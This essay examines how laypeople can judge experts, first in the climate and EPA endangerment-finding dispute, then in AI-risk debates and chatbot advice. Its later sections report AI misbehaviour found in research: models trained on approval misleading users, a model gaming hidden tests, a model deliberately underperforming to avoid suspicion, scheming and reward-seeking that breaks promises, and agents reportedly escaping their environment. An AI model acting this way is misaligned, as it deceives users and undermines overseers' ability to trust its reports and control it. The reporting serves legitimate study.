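Dessler told DeSmog that the report's authors are the best contrarians available, so their report is the best case anyone can make against mainstream science, and its weakness shows how strong that science is. His argument would be more convincing if they had had more time. They worked to a deadline of about seven weeks, and one of them suggested a preface asking readers to "give us a break" and promising to fix omissions later. A better report might still have been unconvincing, but we can't tell from this one.

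Critics also say the authors ignored the replies to their report. McKitrick answers that court conditions resulting from the lawsuit forbid them to act as a group, respond to the public comments or publish a revised version. If he is right, their silence as a group is not a sign of irresponsibility. Individual members have continued to correspond with critics, and he hopes to publish a final report with a complete set of responses.

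That report may now exist, since Dessler (2026) wrote in *The Fix is Still In* on November 12 that one of the authors had told him about a revised version that responds to the criticism. It does not seem to have appeared by early December, so nobody outside the group can yet tell whether it answers the critics point by point. Dessler says that a proper response would address each comment separately, show every change and satisfy an independent editor, as journals require. The IPCC appoints review editors for this purpose. Laypeople could check the first two requirements without understanding the science. They could pick a criticism, such as the one about the Corn Belt, and see whether the authors had answered it or left it out. Dessler has already predicted that the authors won't respond this way and called their report "fossil-fuel propaganda", which is unfair because he hasn't read the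 revision.

### Repeal without the report

EPA repealed the endangerment finding on February 12, 2026, two weeks after Young's ruling. It had cited the group's report at least 16 times in its July proposal, by Waldman's count, but stated in the final rule that it "is not relying on" the report, partly because of commenters' concerns. McKitrick says that EPA neither accepted nor rejected the report, because the agency had concluded that it lacked the authority to issue findings on climate science at all. Lack of authority was EPA's main argument for the repeal, but McKitrick doesn't mention that the agency also cited commenters' concerns.

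The criticism therefore had an effect, but it didn't save the finding. Officials had planned for this possibility from the start. In April 2025 a department official told the authors that the government would make "a two-pronged argument", one part legal and one scientific. Spencer had already gathered that the lawyers thought they could win without the science. When the scientific part became an embarrassment, EPA dropped it and kept the legal part, which relied on recent court rulings that limit agencies to powers Congress has clearly given them. Zeldin had announced his aim in March 2025, before the five authors first met, so the report was not the reason for his decision. Anderson's criteria can help citizens decide whom to believe, but they can't stop an official whose decision doesn't depend on whether anyone believes his experts.

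Environmental lawyers told DeSmog that losing the scientific argument left EPA in a weaker legal position. If the federal government has no power to regulate greenhouse gases, states and cities may claim that power for themselves, and companies could face dozens of different rules. David Pettit, a lawyer for one of the groups challenging the repeal, suspects that EPA also doubted whether a court would accept the five authors as experts. He is an opponent guessing at the agency's motives. But federal judges can exclude unreliable expert testimony, so lawyers have a practical reason to apply criteria like Anderson's even when voters don't.

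The challengers filed their first petition on February 18, and about 20 states and many cities and environmental groups eventually joined the case. In *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, Menton (2026), a blogger who supports the repeal, accuses the challengers of stalling in the hope that a Democratic president will take office in 2029. In April the federal appeals court in Washington decided to deal with preliminary motions before scheduling the main arguments.

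One of those motions concerns the analysis that replaced the group's report. EPA had also argued that limiting emissions from American vehicles would be futile, relying first on the Climate Working Group and then, in the final rule, on a new analysis. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton 2026) reports that on July 29, 2026, most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days, complaining that the new analysis used data and methods EPA had not previously disclosed. Critics had been able to rebut the five authors' report in detail because the department named the authors and gave the public a month to comment, but they had no such opportunity with the new analysis. In mid-August the court had still not ruled on the motions or set a schedule for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That? 2026).

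## Disputes among AI experts

Anderson's criteria had two advantages in the climate dispute: most specialists agreed, and decades of measurements supported their view. Neither is available to a citizen who wants to know how dangerous advanced AI is. Some researchers think that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause human extinction. Others find this far-fetched and worry more about fraud, propaganda or lost jobs. Nobody yet knows who is right, so this case can show how much guidance the criteria give, but not whether that guidance is correct.

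### Prizewinners on both sides

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun has dismissed this fear for years. All three are at level eight of the expertise ranking, so a citizen can't use it to decide which of them to believe. Lindzen also ranked at level eight, but a citizen could see that few climate scientists of his rank agreed with him.

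Machine learning may not be the right field to rank people in. Its researchers know how AI systems learn, but the danger also depends on what companies do with the systems and how well governments control them. CFR, an American foreign policy institute, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts, and only 5 percent expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. These experts would be outside their field if they predicted what future systems will be able to do, just as computer scientists are when they predict how societies will respond.

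In 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists, and Hinton has admitted his mistake. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative website Townhall, uses this mistake against people who warn about AI. The mistake is a good reason not to defer to Hinton about jobs, but a much weaker reason to ignore him about whether engineers can control neural networks. And if inventing neural networks doesn't qualify someone to predict their effects on society, that weakens LeCun's reassurances as well as Hinton's warnings.

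People who study AI safety full-time may seem to be the right specialists, but many of them chose the subject because they already thought AI was dangerous. Suppose that 20 percent of AI researchers are very worried, and that worried researchers are five times as likely as the others to go into safety research. The worried share of safety researchers would then be

(0.20 × 5) / (0.20 × 5 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 56 percent

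before any of them had studied the subject. A majority among safety researchers would therefore be weak evidence of danger. Contrarians could say the same about climate scientists, but the old temperature projections give climate scientists an answer that safety researchers don't have.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those contacted. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent.

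The gap between these figures shows how divided the researchers were. At least half answered 5 percent or less, so that half contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean. The other half must have averaged at least

(16.2 − 2.5) / 0.5 = 27.4 percent

News reports often quote the median or mean estimate as what AI researchers think, although most researchers share neither view. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives individual estimates of the probability of "doom" that range from effectively zero to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent. It also notes that people use "doom" for different outcomes, including extinction and a permanent loss of power.

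The answers also depended on the wording. When Grace's team asked a different group about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control AI, the median rose to 10 percent. That is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Similarly, the researchers as a group gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but only by 2116 the same chance of being able to do every occupation, which is nearly the same achievement. Expertise in building AI evidently doesn't give people stable opinions about its future.

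A University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to give very different results. In mid-2024, O'Donovan's team asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. The team criticized the earlier survey for treating researchers as if they could foresee the future, and pointed out that AI Impacts, which ran it, focuses on existential risk.

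The two results are compatible. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. So the 3 percent figure doesn't show that the other 97 percent consider extinction impossible. But O'Donovan's question has the advantage of letting people name their own worries, while asking about extinction can make it seem more pressing to them than it otherwise would.

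Low participation limits both surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which includes everyone who started the survey. The final analysis covered 4,260 people, or 4.3 percent of those invited. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This kind of check can compare the response rates of junior and senior researchers, but not those of worried and unworried ones, because nobody knows the opinions of people who didn't answer.

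In extreme cases, self-selection can greatly skew estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University put the risk at 50.5 percent on average before the event began, about three times the researchers' mean. People who go to an event about extinction are presumably more worried than most, but the question was also worded slightly differently, and AI had improved in the meantime.

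AI researchers were more optimistic than the public about the balance of AI's risks and benefits, whereas climate scientists are more alarmed than the public about climate change. Only 9 percent of O'Donovan's respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent in a British public survey from 2023. But in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists that O'Donovan's team describes, 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits.

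In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the London survey, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29 percent supported it (Tech Brew, 2025). The newer result suggests growing unease, but the questions differ too much to measure a trend. The questions are also about policy, and someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely may still want to slow down.

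### The official report and the public statements

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest counterpart to the IPCC's assessments. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which came out in February 2026. Bengio, a prominent participant in the dispute, chairs the project, but the report doesn't claim that everyone shares his view. The first edition, from January 2025, stated that some experts considered a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought its severity justified attention.

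A citizen can look up an IPCC report to learn what most climate scientists conclude, but the AI report shows that experts are divided on the most important point. This is still useful to know, because the report comes from a large international group instead of one side. Citizens can also use it to settle smaller questions on which the evidence is better, such as what current systems can do in tests.

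Public statements make AI experts seem more united. In May 2023, Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the Oregon Petition, this statement had many signers with high expertise in at least one relevant field. But it gave no probability, so a researcher who put the risk at 1 percent could have signed it. It does show that many leading researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, so the claim that only cranks do is false.

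The October 2025 statement resembles the Oregon Petition more closely. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, but so did Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 100,000 members of the public, so the total doesn't measure expert opinion. A citizen has to find the relevant experts among the signatories and remember that they endorsed a policy, not an estimate of risk.

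In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which makes a statement easier to sign. The signers know the work firsthand, but a citizen who doesn't know how many of their colleagues declined can't work out what percentage signed.

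### Who gains from a warning?

What an AI company wants people to believe about AI's dangers is much harder to guess than what an oil company wanted a climate scientist to say, which was obvious. Warnings may bring regulations that slow the AI company down, but they also advertise how powerful its products are, and strict rules may keep out smaller competitors. Testimony against a sponsor's interest deserves far more weight than testimony that suits it, so a citizen who can't tell whether a warning suits the company doesn't know how much weight to give it.

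This uncertainty became important in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. EconoTimes asked in *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* whether this was a safety measure or a "strategic retreat". Critics in China called the slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that the Trump administration opposed a pause because it thought China wouldn't join. Such accusations are easy to make and don't show that the warnings are false.

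Lobbying is better evidence of what a company wants. In 2022 OpenAI urged European officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as its own as high-risk, according to documents journalists later obtained. The next year its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly asked the US Senate to regulate AI. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped start a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. OpenAI seems to have wanted lighter rules than Altman's public appeals implied. But the companies wanted different things, so a citizen can't assume that the whole industry shares the same interest.

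People who warn about AI also have funders. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has given hundreds of millions of dollars to research and advocacy on AI safety. Its grantees include AI Impacts and the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement. Critics say that researchers who depend on such money have a reason to present the danger as large. Contrarians make the same charge against climate scientists who depend on government grants.

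In the climate dispute, the best answer to suspicions of bias was that people with opposite interests had reached the same result. The same test is less useful for AI. Some company employees are very worried. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to extinction at 10 percent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. But some academics with no AI company to defend are much less worried, including the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Self-interest can't explain either opinion, so a citizen still faces two groups of apparently sincere experts who disagree.

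Resignations deserve some extra weight because a person who gives up a job to issue a warning probably believes it. In *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Chivers (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had quit, warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of its race toward superintelligence. But Anthropic's founders started the company out of concern about AI safety, and it attracts people who share that concern. The researcher may therefore have held this belief before taking the job, much as Dessler said contrarians may have held theirs before finding sponsors.

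### Whose forecasts came true?

Track records would help most, and some now exist. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

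| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI had solved hundreds of important ones by October 2026 |
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | Todd, who was more optimistic than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
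| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress | About $65 billion |

Two criteria conflict here. Anderson would have a citizen discount company leaders because they profit when investors expect rapid progress. Goldman would have the citizen trust them more than the academics because they have been right more often. Goldman's advice seems better where there are results to check. Conflicts of interest matter because they may lead people into error, and a good record is direct evidence that they haven't. The position that gives company leaders a conflict of interest also lets them see new systems before anyone else does.

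However, progress was rapid during these 18 months, so an executive who always predicted rapid progress, whatever the evidence, would have scored well. Only a period of slow progress could distinguish such an executive from one who knew the field. Some of the old climate projections were too high and others too low, as we would expect from people who weren't leaning toward one answer.

The result also depends on how strict the grading is. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, rated only one of five settled predictions correct. The misses included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Todd treats a forecast that comes true some months late as nearly right, while the site counts it as wrong. The site also picks the "loudest"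 predictions, which are probably not typical. Forecasters also sometimes expect too much. Epoch AI, a research group, found that they expected scores of around 90 percent on one programming test in 2025, when the best systems reached about 80 percent.

A bigger limitation is that these forecasts concern what AI can do, not how much harm it will cause. The chance of a catastrophe has at least two parts:

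P(catastrophe) = P(AI becomes powerful enough) × P(catastrophe, if it does)

Suppose two experts both gave AI a 50 percent chance of becoming powerful enough to cause a catastrophe this century. One thinks such an AI would have a 10 percent chance of causing one, and the other thinks 0.2 percent, so their overall estimates are 5 and 0.1 percent. If rapid progress now convinces both that AI is certain to become powerful enough, their estimates double to 10 and 0.2 percent. Both should be more worried than before, but their estimates still differ by a factor of 50, and the record of capability forecasts doesn't show which is right.

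In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict dangers including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. AI experts typically put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. The institute's follow-up paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored 38 short-term questions and found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Their accuracy on these questions therefore gives no reason to prefer either estimate of the extinction risk.

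The cautious forecasters have predicted economic effects more accurately. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, expected no large changes in output or employment by now, and there have been none. This fits the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), which compares AI to earlier inventions such as electricity, whose effects took decades to spread. Hinton's mistake about radiologists also concerned effects. So a citizen might trust company leaders on the next system's abilities and Narayanan and Kapoor on how soon it will change most workplaces. Neither group's forecasting record shows whether people could keep control of a much more capable system.

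There is now some evidence about whether AI systems can be controlled. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This counts against the view that AI systems will always stay within their limits. It is still a long way from extinction, and experts disagree about whether better engineering will make AI easier to control or greater capabilities will make it harder.

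### Judging before there is a consensus

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until trustworthy experts agree. Experts still disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a citizen who follows this advice has to keep waiting. But suspending judgment doesn't mean assuming the danger is zero. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, multiplied by eight billion people, comes to about 30 million expected deaths. Whether to accept such a risk for new medicines and greater wealth is partly a value judgment, on which Anderson gives scientists no special authority.

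Waiting also favors whoever benefits from the current course. In the climate dispute, doubt helped companies that wanted to keep selling fossil fuels. In the AI dispute, companies keep building more powerful systems while the public decides what to believe. The October 2025 statement would instead make developers wait for a consensus that their work is safe. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, made a related proposal in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's good record on the pace of AI gives a citizen some reason to believe it about how soon superintelligence could arrive, but not about how long a delay would be justified.

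The political theorist Melissa Lane argued in 2014 that second-order assessment isn't enough when experts are uncertain. She thinks citizens also have to judge some of the experts' claims, and that they can learn to do so. Levy would call this trespassing, but citizens can find out where the experts disagree without trying to settle the dispute. People who warn about extinction usually assume that companies will build systems far more capable than people, that these systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that people won't be able to stop them. The track records bear on the first assumption, and incidents like the one at Hugging Face bear on the second. A citizen who knows this can at least tell which new evidence matters.

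Lane also worked with the political scientist Robert Keohane and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer on how scientists should communicate uncertainty. They want scientists to be open about how they reached a conclusion and how sure they are of it. The IPCC's 2007 report left rapid changes in ice sheet flow out of its sea level projections because scientists couldn't estimate them well, and readers who saw only the numbers might have missed this. The problem is worse for estimates of extinction risk. A citizen can find the 5 percent figure in seconds, but there is no agreed method behind it, and many of the researchers who gave such estimates probably didn't calculate them.

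The climate comparison is still useful for judging petitions, lobbying and surveys with vague questions, but it is misleading when used to decide which side is right. LeCun isn't a contrarian in the way Happer is, because there is no established finding about AI catastrophe for him to reject. Hinton and Bengio aren't contrarians either for taking the risk of extinction more seriously than many of their colleagues do. Climate scientists could test their projections against each new year's temperatures, but no one could confirm a correct forecast of human extinction, because no one would survive it.

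Public opinion about AI doesn't show which experts people trust. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), the Associated Press reported on a poll that also found bipartisan concern about jobs. People can hold these views without having heard of Hinton or LeCun. Quoting the two men side by side isn't the false balance that distorted climate coverage, provided journalists explain that the disagreement extends well beyond them.

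## AI systems as the experts

Many people already use AI systems as experts. By 2025 more than 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, mostly for information or practical guidance, according to figures in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026). Someone who asks a chatbot how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide is a novice seeking testimony. Anderson wrote her criteria for human scientists, so applying them to AI systems means looking for counterparts to scientists' degrees, funders and reputations.

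### Training on human approval

Companies train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes. People rank a chatbot's answers, and developers then adjust the chatbot to produce more answers like those ranked highly.

The people who rank answers are often novices on the subject or in a hurry, so they reward answers that look right. Most of these may also be right, but where raters can't tell, training rewards whatever impresses them, such as a confident tone or a long list of reasons. Training on approval can therefore give a system outward signs of trustworthiness similar to the journal layout that Robinson deliberately copied, but without anyone intending it.

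*The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a hedged, accurate one. Training on their ratings would then discourage a system from admitting uncertainty, which is one of the most useful things an expert can do for a layperson.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured the effect of such training in a simulated shop. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what data the AI assistant had about the cheapest product. In 1,200 scenarios the data showed that the product had the feature, in another 1,200 the data showed that it didn't, and in a further 1,200 the data left this open. The researchers compared Llama-3-8b, a small language model, before and after training on user satisfaction.

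| What the assistant's data showed | Told the customer the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Goldman's way of weighing testimony shows how much information the customer lost. Before training, a "yes" from the assistant multiplied the odds that the product had the feature by 87.5/11.8, or about 7.4. After training, it multiplied them by only 97.8/67.9, or about 1.4. A "no" remained strong evidence, multiplying the odds against the feature by about 17 before training and 22 after it. The customer should therefore discount a "yes" but take a "no" seriously, just as one should give less weight to an oil-funded scientist's findings when they suit the company than when they don't.

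Liang and colleagues also estimated the probability the model assigned to each statement. The training did little to make these probabilities less accurate, but the model's answers to customers no longer matched them. However, the study used small models and a reward for immediate satisfaction, so commercial chatbots may behave much better. Shopping advice also differs from climate advice because customers discover within days whether a phone has the feature they wanted, while users who ask about the climate in 2100 don't find out whether the answer was right.

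### Does approval make wrong answers more convincing?

The best-known experiment on this question has proved unreliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and ten minutes to judge its computer programs. Training the model with human feedback barely improved its accuracy but made people more likely to approve its mistakes. In one version of the reading task, they accepted 41 percent of its wrong answers before training and 65 percent afterward.

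In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original paper's code. When they repeated one of the reading experiments with a newer model and more realistic settings, the misleading behavior disappeared. When they also fixed the bugs, training seemed to make the model far more accurate. They didn't rerun the other experiments, but found that about 35 percent of the programming prompts had been cut short.

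The original numbers therefore can't support the claim that ordinary training makes chatbots misleading, though Chandna and colleagues say they don't question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They point out that the faulty setup kept the model from learning to be right, so it could win approval only by being persuasive. Similarly, the model in the simulated shop misled customers most often when it had no information.

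Rewarding persuasion alone has a worse effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for shifting a listener's beliefs. Against stubborn listeners, in a test named after London's Old Bailey court, the model went from making up about one false claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. This training setup is the closest counterpart to an organized doubt campaign, whose sponsors also care what people end up believing and not whether it is true.

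Further training on people's preferences doesn't always make a system more persuasive, though. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training a model on persuasive examples increased its effect on participants' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. Adding a stage of preference optimization, a related way of training on preferences, made no further difference. The researchers hadn't registered their plan in advance, and they tested only one method, so the evidence is modest. Together, these studies show that training can make answers more convincing without making them more correct, but not how often this happens in the chatbots people use.

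### Benchmark scores as credentials

Chatbots don't have doctorates, but they have scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. As with degrees, the subject matters. A high score in mathematics is weak evidence of expertise in climate science, just as Happer's work in atomic physics didn't make him a leading climate scientist. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the best model answered 90.5 percent of the questions correctly. That result would be more useful to someone with a legal problem in Bogotá than a model's average score across all subjects.

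Scores are also open to a kind of cheating that is rare among doctoral candidates. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an outside evaluator. The model put code that revealed information about the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The paper also cites a report by Anthropic on one of its Claude Mythos models, which got unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution. The model wrote in its reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

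In both cases, someone examined how the model reached its score. An outside evaluation that does this is more useful to a layperson than a bare percentage in a company's announcement. METR's role is like that of Goldman's meta-experts. Laypeople still have to find the evaluation and trust that the evaluator had enough access and independence to publish an unfavorable result.

### Testing whether a system is honest

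Anderson judges honesty partly by a person's past conduct. With AI systems, researchers can create the situations in which they want to observe conduct. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for scheming, which is when a system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, found behavior consistent with scheming in leading models from several companies. Other tests look for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts.

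However, a model may behave well because something in the situation indicates a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary on OpenAI's research blog of work by Højmark and colleagues, calls a model reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it has learned about the preferences of its grader, the program or person that scores its output. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

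To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, a grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that required a certain tool, but the model had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

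They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that had no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24 percent when they described it as rewarding honesty. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time in the first case and 9 percent in the second. More training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader.

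This limits what anyone can infer from a good result. The late version kept its promise 91 percent of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded honesty. If a trustworthy system would keep its promise 99 percent of the time, passing a test that obviously rewards honesty multiplies the odds that a system is trustworthy, rather than like the late version, by only about 1.1 (0.99/0.91). Failing multiplies the odds that it is untrustworthy by nine (0.09/0.01). Failing Anderson's test for dialogic irrationality is likewise stronger evidence than passing it.

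OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, which were trained using an automated grader rather than human raters. The trend was also weaker or uncertain in some other programming tests. But similar training is now common, and Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase. They recommend checking models for it during training. Only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can do that, so the public depends on companies being willing to be examined on this criterion.

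### Why a fluent reply proves little

Anyone willing to make up a reason can pass Anderson's test for dialogic irrationality. A chatbot can produce a reason for almost anything within seconds, so it will hardly ever fail the test. The models that researchers rewarded for persuasion made up more claims when the listener was stubborn.

A chatbot's withdrawal of a claim is also weak evidence that the claim was wrong. A scientist who withdraws a claim may lose face, so the withdrawal suggests that the objection was sound. A sycophantic chatbot will withdraw even a true claim after a bad objection. Users can test for this by objecting to a correct answer on a subject they know and seeing whether the system drops it. They can also open the sources it cites. A fluent explanation doesn't make up for a source that doesn't exist or that the system misreported.

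A poor track record is harder to hide with persuasive talk, and Jones and colleagues tested how people use track records when a chatbot advises them. Participants answered 30 hard two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

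When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21 percent. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 percent for the assistant that was always right and 48 percent for the one that was always wrong. This second difference was too small to show that people preferred the inaccurate assistant, but they clearly hadn't learned to avoid it.

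In another experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human ones 65 percent. Jones and colleagues also found that arguing for the truth gave advisers little advantage unless participants were already confident, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The questions were deliberately confusing, and the participants in at least the first experiment were students, so people may do better on familiar subjects. Still, the results support Goldman's view that laypeople can use a track record if someone shows it to them, although nobody will ever do so for many of the questions that chatbots answer.

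### When several models agree

Cautious users may ask several chatbots the same question. As with human experts, agreement among chatbots is weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Many models are trained on overlapping text, and several groups have measured how often the models' errors coincide.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one set of results, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and in another, 97.5 percent of pairs did. More accurate models made more similar errors, so better models won't necessarily be more independent. In the study of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

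Goldman's calculation shows what this does to the value of a second opinion. Imagine two models that each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were random and independent, the second would repeat a mistake by the first only about 3.3 percent of the time, and its agreement would multiply the odds on an answer by

0.90/0.033 ≈ 27

Suppose instead that when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong 60 percent of the time, and picks the same wrong option in 87 percent of those cases. It would then repeat the mistake about 52 percent of the time. To be right 90 percent of the time overall, it would have to agree with about 96 percent of the first model's correct answers, so its agreement would multiply the odds by

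0.96/0.52 ≈ 1.8

For 98.4 percent of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote among them was right only 84.3 percent of the time, worse than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that the remedy is better models or reliable sources, not consensus.

A model's confidence doesn't solve the problem either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 science questions and found six that all four got wrong. When models from the two companies gave the same wrong answer, each usually repeated it when asked again several times. The sample is small, and some of the shared errors may be due to faulty questions. But a user who sees two companies' chatbots give the same answer every time could easily mistake this for strong confirmation.

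### One AI adviser or two opposing ones

Some researchers hope to help laypeople by making AI systems argue against each other, so that each exposes the other's errors. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with skeptical ones. In some sessions, two copies of the model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right half the time. Participants could ask questions in both kinds of session.

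| Participants and help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64% | 71% |
| Mainstream, single adviser | 63% | 56% |
| Skeptical, debate | 62% | 69% |
| Skeptical, single adviser | 59% | 64% |

Debate raised accuracy in both groups by about seven percentage points. Rahman and colleagues emphasize that its advantage over the single adviser was larger for people with mainstream views, but the table shows this is because the adviser made those people less accurate. People who started with the correct answer kept it only 49 percent of the time when the adviser argued against it.

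However, the comparison gives the single adviser a handicap, because few people would consult a chatbot that was wrong half the time. The results make it possible to estimate what a better one would do. Participants ended up correct in about 84 percent of sessions in which the adviser was right, and in 37 percent of those in which it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right with probability *a*, their accuracy would be

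0.84*a* + 0.37(1 − *a*)

Participants' accuracy would reach debate's 70 percent when *a* is about 0.7. They would do better than with debate if the adviser were right 90 percent of the time, answering correctly about 79 percent of the time. So debate is most useful when the adviser is unreliable or may have a reason to mislead. Laypeople often don't know whether either is true.

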